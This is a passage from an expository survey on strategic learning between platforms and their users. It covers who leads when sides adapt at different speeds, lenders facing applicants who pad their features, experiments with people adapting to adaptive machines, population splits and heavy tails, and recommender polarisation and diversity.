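Zrnic and colleagues argue that whichever side updates less often leads. If so, a platform's speed affects where the two sides end up as well as how they get there. This is compatible with the theorems for opposed objectives, in which the endpoint is the same whichever side is faster, because the two results make different assumptions about the slower side. In the theorems, the slower side follows the current slope of its loss, while Zrnic and colleagues assume that it learns to take the faster side's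 reaction into account.

### Slow platforms lead and fast platforms follow

In their terms, a platform is *proactive* if it updates less often than its users and *reactive* if it updates more often. Each update by the slower side starts a new *epoch*.

The best choice for users depends on how quickly the platform adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best with whatever gets past that filter. If the filter retrains many times before spammers next change their messages, getting past the current version helps them little, so they need messages that will still get through after the filter has adapted to them.

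Users can find their best choice by trial and error over many epochs, without knowing how the algorithm works. Zrnic and colleagues assume only that users have *no regret* in the long run, which means that their average loss approaches what they would have lost by repeating the best single choice throughout. When the platform is slow, this is the best choice against its current setting, whereas a fast platform makes it the best choice after accounting for the platform's reaction.

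A slow platform can find the leader-follower equilibrium in which it leads by experimenting. In each epoch it deploys a slightly altered setting, waits for users to adapt and records its loss. It then moves its setting in the opposite direction from the alteration, and moves further if the loss was high. Zrnic and colleagues proved that this works if the platform's loss, measured after users have responded, is a convex function of its setting. When epochs are long enough for users to adapt, the average excess loss over T epochs is at most a constant times T^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many epochs, so a platform that updates once a week could need many years.

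A fast platform doesn't need to experiment, because ordinary gradient descent on the current data brings it close to its best response before the users move again. In each epoch, the users therefore get the payoff of a leader whose follower has already responded. If their average regret over those payoffs goes to zero, and small differences in past play change their next choice only slightly, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which users lead.

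Zrnic and colleagues conclude that a platform can choose who leads by choosing its speed, if it can tell how fast its users adapt. They suggest that large companies could estimate how fast users adapt from how quickly their data change.

### Applicants who hold back

A platform can prefer to let its users lead, and Zrnic and colleagues give a regression example in which the users prefer this too.

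Suppose a lender predicts how much applicants will repay from one feature, such as reported income. On honest data the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct weight on it is 1. The lender chooses a weight x. The applicants want a high prediction, and together they can raise the feature by any amount z up to a budget B = 2, at no cost. Apart from unavoidable noise, the two sides' losses are

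lender: (1 − x)²/2 + (xz)²/2

applicants: −xz

The lender's first term measures the error from giving honest information the wrong weight, and its second measures the error from padding. The lender's best response to z is x = 1/(1 + z²), so the lender puts less weight on a feature the more applicants pad it.

If the lender leads, applicants use their whole budget for any positive weight x it announces. The lender's loss is then (1 − x)²/2 + 2x², which is lowest at x = 0.2. If the applicants lead, they know that the weight will fall as they increase their padding z, so their gain is z/(1 + z²), which is highest at z = 1.

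| Padding z | Lender's best weight x | Lender's excess loss | Applicants' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 1 (applicants lead) | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 2 (lender leads) | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

When applicants pad the feature by 2, the lender almost ignores it, so the prediction rises no more than if they had padded it by 0.5. Applicants who foresee this pad less, which also makes the feature more useful to the lender. With a budget of 1 or less, applicants use all of it whichever side moves first, and the two equilibria are the same.

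The outcome in the last row is also a Nash equilibrium. Applicants pad by 2 against any positive weight, so the lender gains nothing from announcing its weight first. The two orders lead to different outcomes only because applicants pad less when they move first.

That restraint is hard to achieve. Zrnic and colleagues treat the applicants as one player who chooses a common z, but a single applicant among thousands can't change the lender's weight, so they would gain from padding by the full 2 while the others stopped at 1. Zhu and colleagues found that users who look ahead but act alone still end up at the Nash equilibrium. The Uber drivers could lead because they logged off together.

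The example also depends on the lender's formula having no constant term. If the lender could subtract the same amount from every prediction, it could cancel a shift that all applicants share, and padding would gain them nothing in either order.

### Simulations with a classifier

Zrnic and colleagues also studied a logistic-regression classifier in a setting where only the people who should be rejected can change their features, by at most B. They proved that neither side does worse when these people lead than when they follow, whatever the original data look like.

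When the platform leads, users pad as much as they can, and the classifier is already the platform's best response to that padding. Users who lead can get the same result by padding just as much, so leading can't leave them worse off. If they pad differently, the platform can keep its old classifier, and the new padding will harm that classifier no more than the old padding did. So the platform can't end up worse off when users lead either.

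To test whether the difference is greater than zero, the researchers simulated 100 people, each with one feature. Before any padding, the feature averaged 2 among people who should be approved and −2 among the rest. Each run lasted 50,000 epochs, and the faster side updated 200 times per epoch. The slower side tried small changes, while the faster side used gradient descent.

With a budget of 2, both sides did clearly better when users led if 10% or 50% of people deserved approval. If 90% did, or if the budget was 1, the two equilibria were the same. A second set of runs used two features and replaced the budget with a penalty for moving, λz²/2. With λ = 1, both sides again did better when users led. With λ = 20, the gap shrank, and it disappeared when 90% deserved approval.

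So in more than one model, both sides can gain from reversing the order, mainly when users can change their features a lot. But the simulated users were programmed to take the platform's reaction into account, so the simulations can't show whether real users would.

### What anticipation adds

If both sides only follow their current slopes, their relative speed can affect the path they take and whether they settle, but it can't move a resting point, because both slopes are zero there at any speed. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (Chasnov, 2024) therefore treats differences in speed, stability and anticipation as separate parts of a theory of how people and machines adapt to each other.

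A slower side that anticipates the faster side's reaction follows a different slope:

slope in its own choice + (slope in the other side's choice) × (change in the other side's best response per unit of its own choice)

The second part can move the resting point, but in a zero-sum game it is zero by the envelope theorem. Zrnic and colleagues note that in such a game, following is never worse than leading, and that the order of play makes no difference exactly when a Nash equilibrium exists.

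The spam game with α = 2 shows how the outcome moves when the actual costs are not exactly opposed. Substituting one side's best response into the other side's cost gives the two leader-follower equilibria:

| | Filter x | Spammers z | Filter's cost | Spammers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither anticipates | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.444 | −0.111 |
| Filter leads | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.400 | −0.040 |
| Spammers lead | 0.571 | 1.143 | 0.327 | −0.143 |

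The convergence theorems give the first row as the endpoint at every speed. They use the function F, which counts the filter's trouble with old spam as a gain for the spammers. Spammers who anticipate the filter's reaction can use it to change that term, so the outcome now depends on whether they care about that trouble. If they did, they would stay at 1.333. Since they don't, they do best at 1.143, the same position as in their best joint plan.

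Both sides prefer the outcome in the last row, but a fast filter reaches it only if the spammers think ahead and act together. If the spammers only follow their current slope, a faster filter ends up with the same cost of 0.444 and would do better to fix its target at 0.8.

Users may also be able to choose their speed. Zrnic and colleagues warn that if both sides wanted to lead, each might slow down to become the leader, which could prevent them from interacting at all. The spam game has no such contest because the filter does better as the follower.

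### Committing to a threshold

Conger and colleagues simulated a platform that doesn't adapt, using the same classifier and users as in their comparison of three speeds. A threshold of x = 1.5 would have minimised the classifier's initial loss, but they set it at 2.2 and kept it there while the users adapted. The classifier started with a higher loss than one that followed the slope of its loss, but ended with a lower one, and the users ended up worse off.

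Conger and colleagues call this strategy naïve, but it amounts to leading. The high fixed threshold helped the classifier because the users ended up closer to their reference distribution. The users in this model maximise F, so no fixed threshold can bring F below its equilibrium value. But F subtracts the users' moving cost, which isn't part of the classifier's loss, so that loss equals F plus the moving cost. If the loss falls while F doesn't, the moving cost must have fallen.

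A platform that commits to a fixed target has to choose it carefully. In the spam game, any fixed target between about 0.67 and 0.93 gives the filter a lower loss than adapting does, but a target of 1 raises its loss to 0.5. To find a good target, the platform must either know how users will respond or run experiments, as Zrnic and colleagues propose. It must also avoid retraining once users have settled, even though moving from 0.8 to 0.6 would lower the filter's loss for a while.

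### People playing against a machine

Experiments can test whether people anticipate an algorithm's reaction. In an early study, *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people played movement games based on the prisoner's dilemma and on rope pulling. The pairs mostly settled on Nash equilibria, but individuals who played both roles, using two hands, found cooperative solutions.

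Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, replaced one of the players with a machine whose speed they could control. They ran three experiments online, each with 20 different people. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number the machine chose, m, which they couldn't see:

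person: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine: m²/2 + h² − hm

These costs are neither aligned nor opposed. The machine's best response is m = h, and the person's is h = m/3 − 2/15. The researchers chose the numbers so that different kinds of equilibrium would lie at different positions:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
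| Person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent at seven rates: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At each update it closed that fraction of the gap between m and h. Every participant played against each rate twice, in random order, for 40 seconds at a time. The software sometimes mirrored the controls so that participants couldn't memorise a good position.

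At the slowest rate, people played close to the Nash equilibrium. As the rate increased, their typical position shifted until, at the fastest rate, they played close to the equilibrium in which the person leads. Positions at the slowest rate differed significantly from this human-led equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true. The shift lowered the participants' costs. Chasnov and colleagues point out that it wouldn't have occurred if people had followed the current slope of their cost, as the machine did.

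Participants could anticipate the machine without reasoning about it. Suppose someone at the Nash equilibrium moves the cursor from −0.2 to 0. If the machine stays at −0.2, their cost rises from 0.144 to 0.164 and they go back. If the machine follows at once, their cost falls to 0.096 and they keep going. With a fast machine, the bar already includes the machine's reaction, so trial and error is enough to make the person a leader.

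The slowest condition provides limited evidence because the machine, at a rate of 0, stayed at its Nash position throughout. The condition therefore tested only whether people could find their best response to a fixed opponent.

A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used a slow machine that did adapt. It tested five adaptation rates in games where the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers, with 30 participants in each version. In the version with two numbers each, the person's numbers were both −0.25 at the Nash equilibrium and both 0.25 at the human-led equilibrium. People ended near the Nash equilibrium at a rate of 0.001, near 0 at a rate of 0.01 and near the human-led equilibrium at a rate of 0.1. The machine's cost was lowest at the middle rate, because its optimum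 happened to lie halfway between the two equilibria.

Isa and colleagues then showed another 30 participants a grid of shaded dots around the cursor. The dots showed the cost of each nearby position if the machine stayed where it was, so participants saw the current slope but not how the machine would react. They still moved towards the human-led equilibrium as the machine became faster, but overall they played closer to the Nash equilibrium than participants without the grid. This is what one would expect if the shift happens because people anticipate the machine's reaction.

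The comparison may be flawed, though, because the software took 60 samples per second with the first display and 24 with the second, the grid. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published procedure suggests, it was slower in real time with the grid. At a rate of 0.01, it would have taken about 2.9 seconds to close half the gap instead of 1.2. A slower machine also moves play towards the Nash equilibrium.

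Simulations by Isa and colleagues support the trial-and-error explanation. The simulated person tried two nearby positions, let the machine react to each for ten steps, and moved towards whichever gave the better result. Play ended at the Nash equilibrium with a slow machine and at the human-led equilibrium with a fast one, even when the person controlled 64 numbers and the machine 128.

These experiments resemble a personalised feed more than a credit score, because the machine adapted to one person, who could influence it without anyone else's help. But participants saw their exact cost dozens of times per second. A viewer who must wait days to see how a feed reacts would find it much harder to learn to lead it.

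### A machine that chooses its own rule

In Chasnov and colleagues' other two experiments, the machine changed how it reacted to people. It followed a rule such as m = Lh, where L is the strength of its reaction, and revised the rule after every two 20-second trials.

The second experiment used these pairs of trials to estimate how people responded to the machine. In one trial of each pair, the machine added a small constant to its rule. The change in the person's position, divided by the change in the machine's, gave an estimate of how strongly the person reacted. The machine then adopted the best rule for that estimate. People responded to each new rule, and over ten rounds this made them better off and the machine worse off. At the predicted endpoint, h is about 0.28 and m about 0.37, so the person's cost is 0.060 and the machine's is 0.043. The machine's rules shifted significantly towards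 this endpoint, but the change in people's positions was not statistically significant.

The third experiment didn't estimate people's reactions at all. The machine tried two slightly different values of L, compared its own costs and moved L in the cheaper direction. Under the rule m = Lh, the part of the person's cost that is proportional to h is

(2/15 − 22L/75)h

The person does best at h = 0.2 when L is 1, and at h = 0 when L is 5/11. At the second point, the machine also has its lowest possible cost. Over ten rounds, people's positions moved from the human-led equilibrium towards this point. By the end, the machine's costs did not differ significantly from the optimum, although its rule had not quite reached the predicted value.

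Participants were still responding well to what they saw, but the machine had changed the problem so that their best response served the machine's goal. They did worse than when they led, with a predicted cost of 0.096 instead of 0.080, but better than at the Nash equilibrium.

Here the machine led even though it reacted to the cursor immediately. It could lead because it changed its rule slowly enough for people to adapt to each version. A platform's retraining speed therefore doesn't determine who leads if the platform can also design how its algorithm reacts. For example, a recommender could respond instantly to every click while its designers adjusted the strength of that response over several months.

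The steering also worked when Chasnov and colleagues started the machine from a different rule, placed its optimum at nine different points or replaced the quadratic costs with other functions. Whether the steering harms people depends on the cost function that designers give the machine. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a device such as an exoskeleton could use the wearer's energy consumption as its cost function, so that steering would reduce the wearer's effort. But designers often can't measure what a person wants. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, 2026) studies this problem in experiments with 80 people, in which a machine tries to help someone while observing only their actions.

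## Why a population splits in two or grows a long tail

When Conger and colleagues ran a classifier and its users at three relative speeds, the users split from one group into two. One group stayed near the starting point and the other settled beyond the classifier's threshold. A single formula for the settled population shows when such a split can occur and how many users end up far from the rest.

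### The settled population

A population settles when the landscape that drives it is level wherever there are users. Under opposed objectives, this means that

f1(z, x) − α log(ρ(z)/ρ̃(z)) − P(z) = a constant

where P(z) = ∫ W(z − z′) dρ(z′) is the peer influence on a user at z. Solving for ρ gives

opposed: ρ(z) = ρ̃(z) × exp((f1(z, x) − P(z))/α) / C

The number C makes the shares add up to 1. Under aligned objectives, the coupling loss has the other sign:

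aligned: ρ(z) = ρ̃(z) × exp(−(f1(z, x) + P(z))/α) / C

So the settled population is the reference distribution multiplied at each position by a factor that depends on the algorithm's loss there. Opposed users gather where the loss is high, and aligned users gather where it is low. Without peer influence, the formula for opposed users matches the one for a fast population's best response, but in a steady state it holds at any speed. With peer influence, ρ appears on both sides of the equation, so finding it usually requires a numerical solution.

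### One peak or two

The number of peaks depends on how the logarithm of ρ bends. Two peaks must have a trough between them, and the logarithm can't bend downwards at a trough. So if it bends downwards everywhere, the population has only one peak.

With one feature and aligned objectives, the second derivative is

(log ρ)″ = (log ρ̃)″ − (f1″ + P″)/α

The first term is at most −λ̃, by the definition of λ̃. If the coupling loss is convex, f1″ is never negative. If W is convex, P is an average of convex functions, so P″ is never negative either. When both are convex, the whole expression is negative, so a population of aligned users keeps one peak however easily the users can move.

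For opposed objectives, the sign of f1″ changes:

(log ρ)″ = (log ρ̃)″ + (f1″ − P″)/α ≤ −λ̃ + Λ1/α

The right-hand side is negative exactly when αλ̃ is larger than Λ1, which is the curvature condition. The condition that guarantees convergence therefore also rules out two peaks, and the same argument works for any number of features. So the convergence theorems do not cover any simulation in which opposed users settle into two groups.

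Peer influence can prevent a split even when the curvature condition fails. If the curvature of W is at least w everywhere, the user distribution has one peak as long as αλ̃ + w is larger than Λ1. This may keep applicants who copy one another closely in a single group. Peer influence doesn't improve the convergence guarantee, though, because it doesn't stop the group as a whole from drifting.

### A split at a fixed threshold

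Suppose a lender never changes its threshold, and its loss on an applicant who won't repay is

f1 = log(1 + exp(3z − 4.5))

The applicant's chance of approval, q(z), is then one half at z = 1.5. The reference distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.1, α is 0.1, and the applicants don't influence one another. Here αλ̃ is 1 and Λ1 is 2.25, so the curvature condition fails.

An applicant who moves slightly further out gains 3q(z) per unit of distance but loses 10αz per unit to the penalty for moving.

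| Position z | Reward for moving further | Pull back if α = 0.1 | Pull back if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.86 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.99 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

With α = 0.1, a little padding hardly improves an applicant's chances, so applicants at 0.5 drift back. Those at 2.5 drift further out, because the reward there exceeds the pull. The reward and the pull balance at about 0.04, 1.5 and 2.96. The population has equal peaks at the outer two positions and a trough at 1.5, where the density is about 1/84 of that at the peaks. Half the applicants end up on each side of the threshold.

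With α = 0.3, the pull is stronger than the reward everywhere beyond about 0.01. The curvature condition now holds, and the population has a single peak there.

The condition can also fail without a split. It fails for every α below 0.225, but this population has two peaks only if α is between about 0.026 and 0.123. Above that range, moving is too hard for a second group to form. Below it, moving is so easy that the first group disappears and nearly everyone ends up far beyond the threshold.

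Within the range, the group sizes are very sensitive to the moving cost. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.11 cuts the share of applicants beyond the threshold from one half to about 3%.

Conger and colleagues call such splits polarisation, although the two groups don't differ in their opinions or circumstances. All the applicants have the same reference distribution and the same reward for approval. Which group an applicant belongs to at a given time depends on the random jitter in their movement, and they can later cross to the other.

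Crossing is slow because it requires a run of random jitter that happens to go against the pull. If everyone starts near 0, each group takes shape within a few units of time, but the second group needs roughly 200 units to reach half its final size. A lender that checked its data soon after introducing the threshold would conclude that hardly anyone was gaming it.

### Why split populations can still settle

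In the 2024 paper by Conger and colleagues, users also ended in two groups in the run that converged without a guarantee from the theorem. The theorem's formula gives a rate of −0.483 for this run, but both sides' losses approached their final values at a rate of about 0.192.

The split helps to explain this, because a trough can form only where the coupling loss bends at least as strongly as the restraints on users, so few users remain where the condition fails. In the fixed-threshold example, the net curvature is −1.25 at the trough but about 0.89 at both peaks. Most applicants are close to a peak and return to it after a small disturbance, but the theorem must also hold for a population concentrated at the trough.

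Conger and colleagues (2025) found that a game also converged despite narrowly failing their condition for several groups. They attribute this to jitter, which kept enough of the population in the region where the condition held.

Some theory also applies to these cases. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Wang and Chizat, 2026) proves exponential convergence near an equilibrium without assuming displacement convexity. The rate depends on the *Poincaré constant* of the steady state, which measures how quickly jitter evens out differences across a distribution. A population with two peaks can have a positive Poincaré constant, but a deep trough between them makes it small. In the fixed-threshold example, the resulting rate is only about 0.0035 because crossing between the groups is slow.

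This explains convergence when the threshold is fixed, but it doesn't fully cover a classifier that adapts. For opposed objectives, Wang and Chizat assume that both sides have jitter, but the classifier in these simulations has a single setting and no jitter.

Conger and colleagues also simulated applicants who could change two features at once, for example by cancelling a credit card and reporting a different income. The applicants competed with a classifier that adapted at the same speed, and again split into two groups. The simulation ended at t = 4, so it shows that a split can form with two features but not whether it lasts.

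### What the mean leaves out

In the fixed-threshold example, the applicants' mean position is 1.5, but hardly any of them are there. If they all were, the lender's average loss on them would be 0.69. The actual average is about 2.17, because half the applicants are far beyond the threshold.

The mean is also a poor guide to how applicants would respond to a new threshold:

| Threshold | Mean position once applicants settle |
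|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 1.7 | 0.04 |

A lender that experimented only around 1.7 would see little effect from changing the threshold. One that tried 1.4 and 1.6 and drew a straight line through the results would predict a mean of −1.1 at 1.7, which is far too low. The mean changes abruptly because applicants switch groups, while the groups hardly move.

The 2024 run with two peaks is the one where plain gradient descent did better than a method that fits a straight line to the population's mean. The line-fitting method kept the classifier near 0. Gradient descent used the classifier's loss on the users as they were at each moment, including those who had broken away, so it didn't need to predict the split. The line-fitting method tried to predict how users would respond, but it summarized them by their mean, which left out the most important change, the split.

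The comparison doesn't show that planning ahead is worse than following the current slope. A method that predicted the whole distribution might do better than either. The mean may also be enough when moving is difficult and the population keeps its shape, as in the two-number model. But a platform that records only the mean can't tell whether these conditions hold.

### How far the tail extends

The same formula describes the few users who end up far from everyone else. Far beyond the threshold, the logarithmic loss grows almost in a straight line, by b per unit of distance (b is 3 in the example). What this does to the tail depends on the reference distribution:

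| Reference distribution far out | Coupling loss far out | Settled population far out (opposed objectives) |
|---|---|---|
| normal with variance v | grows like bz | normal with variance v, centred further out by vb/α |
| exponential, e^(−rz) | grows like bz | exponential, e^(−(r − b/α)z), if α is above b/r |
| any shape | never exceeds M | the same shape, multiplied by at most e^(M/α) |

In the first case, the tail moves outwards but keeps its shape. In the fixed-threshold example, the shift is 0.1 × 3/0.1 = 3, so the far tail looks like that of a normal distribution centred at 3. Users still become rare very quickly beyond 3.

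The algorithm makes an exponential tail heavier. Suppose r is 10 and α is 0.4. Without the algorithm, the density falls by more than 99.99% per unit of distance. With it, r − b/α is 2.5 and the density falls by about 92%. At α = 0.3 or below, the reward for moving further is at least as strong as the pull back, so users keep spreading outwards and there is no steady state. The convergence theorems do not cover exponential tails, because the logarithm of such a tail is a straight line and λ̃ is zero.

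If the reward grows faster than linearly, even a normal reference distribution may not be enough to produce a steady state. With the squared mismatch from the spam example and a reference variance of 1, the population settles at a variance of 2 when α is 2, but it has no steady state when α is 1 or less.

A bounded loss, such as the probability of a wrong decision, has a much weaker effect. In the simulation with two features, the coupling loss never exceeded 0.5 and α was 0.5, so the steady-state density at any position could be at most e (about 2.7) times the reference density there. A bounded loss can still produce a second peak if the classifier is steep enough, but it can't change how quickly the far tail thins out.

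Under aligned objectives, a growing loss makes the tail thinner, because users who are far out have more reason to return.

Conger and colleagues mention large tails as a possible outcome of their model, but their simulations focus on peaks. Strictly, a distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail eventually exceeds every exponential tail. By that definition, none of the tails from a normal or exponential reference here is heavy. The best-known heavy tail is a *power law*, in which the density falls as z raised to a fixed negative power.

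If z is the logarithm of the hours someone watches, an exponential tail in z becomes a power law in hours. With the numbers above, the share of people who watch more than h hours falls like h^(−10) without the algorithm and like h^(−2.5) with it. On this scale, jitter changes everyone's hours by similar percentages rather than similar amounts, which economists call multiplicative growth. The power law was already in the reference distribution, and the algorithm only made the tail heavier. A normal reference on the same scale gives a lognormal distribution of hours, which is heavy-tailed but not a power law.

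### Where power laws come from

Models that produce a power law without assuming one at the start usually describe the popularity of items, not the traits of users. The two can change in opposite directions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates the repeated retraining of recommendation algorithms on data from online shopping and music streaming. As users relied more on recommendations, individual users could come to consume a wider variety of items, while total demand often became more concentrated on popular ones.

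The phrase "long tail" can also be confusing because, in retail, it refers to the many niche items that each sell a little. A heavy tail in the distribution of popularity means instead that a few items are enormously popular. A recommender can therefore shrink the long tail of niche items while making the popularity distribution more heavy-tailed.

A 1998 model of web traffic, in *Novelty and Social Search in the World Wide Web*, shows how recommendation can produce a power law. With probability ν, a visit goes to a site that nobody has visited before. Otherwise the visitor follows other people's recommendations and picks a known site with probability proportional to its number of visitors. After t visits in total, a site with n visitors grows at a rate of

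(1 − ν) × n/t

A site discovered at time t₀ therefore has about (t/t₀)^(1 − ν) visitors at time t. Sites with more than n visitors are those discovered before t × n^(−1/(1 − ν)), and the share of sites that old is n^(−1/(1 − ν)). The number of sites with exactly n visitors therefore falls as n^(−(1 + 1/(1 − ν))).

When users rarely discover new sites, this exponent is just above 2. Data on visits by AOL users gave 2.03, which corresponds to about 3% of visits going to new sites. This match supports the model, but it doesn't show that recommendations caused the pattern, because other mechanisms can produce similar exponents.

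Pavel Krapivsky and Sidney Redner showed that when items in this kind of model attract new links in proportion to a power of the number they already have, the distribution of links follows a power law only if that power is exactly 1. Very popular items are much rarer if the power is smaller, and a few items attract nearly all the links if it is larger.

*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) examines the extreme case of one user and two items. In a recommendation model by Bellina and colleagues, the chance of clicking on an item is proportional to a power of its rating, and each click adds one to that rating. If the power is above 1, the user eventually clicks on only one item. If it is exactly 1 and both ratings start at 1, the first item's long-run share of clicks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. In both cases, chance differences in early clicks can determine which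 item gets more clicks in the long run.

Real feeds are unlikely to meet the exact proportion, which makes power laws in popularity data puzzling. In *Scale-free network growth by ranking*, Fortunato, Flammini and Menczer offer an explanation that needs only a ranking. If the item in position R attracts new links in proportion to R^(−a), its total is also roughly proportional to R^(−a), so the number of items with more than n links is proportional to n^(−1/a). The distribution of links is therefore a power law with exponent 1 + 1/a for any positive a.

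The ranking can be by age, popularity or some quality unrelated to links. It also doesn't matter if each person sees only a random subset of the items, provided the subset is a constant share of the total. *Rank-based attachment leads to power law graphs* (2009) confirms mathematically that the exponent depends on how strongly people favour high ranks, not on what determines the ranking.

Fortunato and colleagues tested the idea with search-engine logs, in which the chance of a click fell as a power of rank, with exponent a = 1.6. After allowing for how many results different searches returned, they predicted an exponent of 2.1 for the distribution of links between web pages, which matched existing measurements.

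Recommendation can also concentrate popularity without producing a clean power law. *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation that started from real film ratings and repeatedly replaced each user's oldest choice with one from a list of 20 recommendations. Inequality was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all films are equally popular and close to 1 if one film gets all the attention. With an algorithm that favoured popular films, the coefficient rose from 0.67 to 0.88 in MovieLens data and from 0.82 to 0.95 in Netflix data. An algorithm that favoured niche films lowered it to about 0.3 in both, but its recommendations were less accurate.

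Recommendations could concentrate attention even more than choosing films in proportion to their popularity, because a short list excludes most films, while any film can attract a viewer under the proportional rule. When Zeng and colleagues switched from the algorithm that favoured popular films to the one that favoured niche films, inequality fell only part of the way, because the system had lost the data it needed to recommend some of the neglected films.

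An algorithm can amplify a heavy tail that it did not create. The simulation in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) starts with a social network in which a few creators have far more followers than the rest. Ranking posts by popularity gave the creators with the most followers about 10,000 extra recommendations each, and those with fewer than 30 followers almost none.

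The mechanism is hard to identify from earnings data. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, studied monthly earnings on Patreon, where fans pay creators they mostly find on other platforms. Among creators who used only one other platform, earnings followed power laws with exponents of 1.80 for YouTube, 1.84 for Instagram, 1.93 for Twitch and 1.94 for Facebook. A lower exponent means more inequality. Strauss and colleagues interpret exponents near 2 as a sign that attention goes almost entirely to creators who are already popular.

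However, the model of web traffic can't produce an exponent below 2, even if no visits go to new sites. The ranking model can, with the parameter *a* between about 1.06 and 1.25. The estimates therefore fit a ranked feed somewhat better than a simple copying process. But the researchers had to fill in missing earnings, especially for large creators, which could have affected the exponents.

Instagram's exponent fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024, which could mean that its algorithm had come to favour popular creators more. But Strauss and colleagues point out that earnings also depend on how many viewers become paying fans. If earnings per unit of attention rose roughly as a creator's audience size to the power 0.31, the exponent would fall by this amount even if the distribution of attention hadn't changed.

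## Whether shared goals can also divide users

If a recommender and its users share a convex coupling loss and everyone faces the same algorithm setting, the distribution of users keeps a single peak. Many models of recommenders end with users in opposed camps, even though the recommender is designed only to show people what they like. In these models, the recommender can show each user different content, or users can ignore one another or leave.

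### Two users who almost agree

Imagine a platform that recommends political news to users whose opinions, z, range from 0 to 1. In a model that De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) use in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, each item moves its reader part of the way towards the item's own position, r:

next z = (1 − a) × z + a × r

The weight a (α in the paper) ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly content influences users. The recommender predicts that people will engage with content they agree with, so it shows r = 1 to users above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else.

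Suppose a is 0.2 and two users start at 0.51 and 0.49:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.686 | 0.749 |
| Second user | 0.49 | 0.392 | 0.314 | 0.251 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.498 |

Each step removes a fifth of a user's remaining distance to the nearer end, so the two users approach 1 and 0.

In this example, users divide even though nobody gains from it. When both sides want to reduce the mismatch, (z − r)²/2, the recommender gives each user the better of its two items, and the user's update is a gradient descent step on the same mismatch. Users divide because the recommender has only two items, both extreme. If it could offer every user an item at r = z, the mismatch would be zero and nobody would move.

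The single-peak result doesn't apply because the recommender personalises. When every user gets the nearer item, the loss at z is the smaller of z²/2 and (1 − z)²/2. Each curve is convex, but the smaller of the two is lowest at z = 0 and z = 1 and highest at z = 0.5.

A moving cost, α, makes the split milder. Suppose the reference distribution is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.1. The earlier formula for a settled population with aligned objectives then gives peaks at 0.25 and 0.75 when α = 0.1, and the density between them falls to about 54% of its peak height. When α = 1, the peaks are at about 0.45 and 0.55, and the density between them is only 1% lower than at the peaks. So this recommender produces two peaks at any moving cost, but they are noticeable only if users change their opinions easily.

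### Diversity and its cost

De Pasquale and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which the recommender shows a random item with probability k and a matching one otherwise. Users with opinions above 0.5 then see content that averages 1 − k/2. With k = 0.2, the two groups settle around 0.9 and 0.1, though a user occasionally crosses from one to the other. Opinions become less extreme, but the groups remain about 0.8 apart.

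The simulation had 100 users and ran for 30 steps, with 200 trials for each level of diversity. Half the users started between 0.3 and 0.5 and the others between 0.5 and 0.7. As the share of random content rose, polarisation fell, but so did engagement.

The size of this trade-off depends on how one measures engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that it is proportional to z × r, so a user at 0 who gets a perfectly matched item at 0 adds nothing. The platform would then maximize engagement by showing r = 1 to everyone, which would bring all users together at 1. In the long run, raising k from 0 to 0.2 lowers this measure by about 18%. If opinions and content ran from −1 to 1 instead, so that a match counted equally at both ends, the fall would be 36%. The fall might be smaller on a real platform, because people also engage with content that makes them angry.

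Random items are a crude way to add diversity, since many won't interest the user. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest ranking items by relevance while guaranteeing each viewpoint a minimum share of attention. The recommender can then look for items that express a different view but suit the user in other respects, such as topic.

Diversity can also keep creators on the platform. In another of the paper's examples, creators tend to leave if fewer than 10% of users see their work. One niche creator is the favourite of only 10 users out of 210. If the recommender shows everyone their favourite, this creator will almost certainly leave, and the value each of those 10 users gets will drop from 0.9 to 0.2. If the recommender also shows the creator to 15 users from a larger group, who each get 0.4 instead of 0.9, the creator stays with a probability of 87%. The larger group loses 7.5 in total, about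 as much as the small group would have lost if the creator had left, so diversity here mainly shifts the loss from the small group to the larger one.

### The influence of friends

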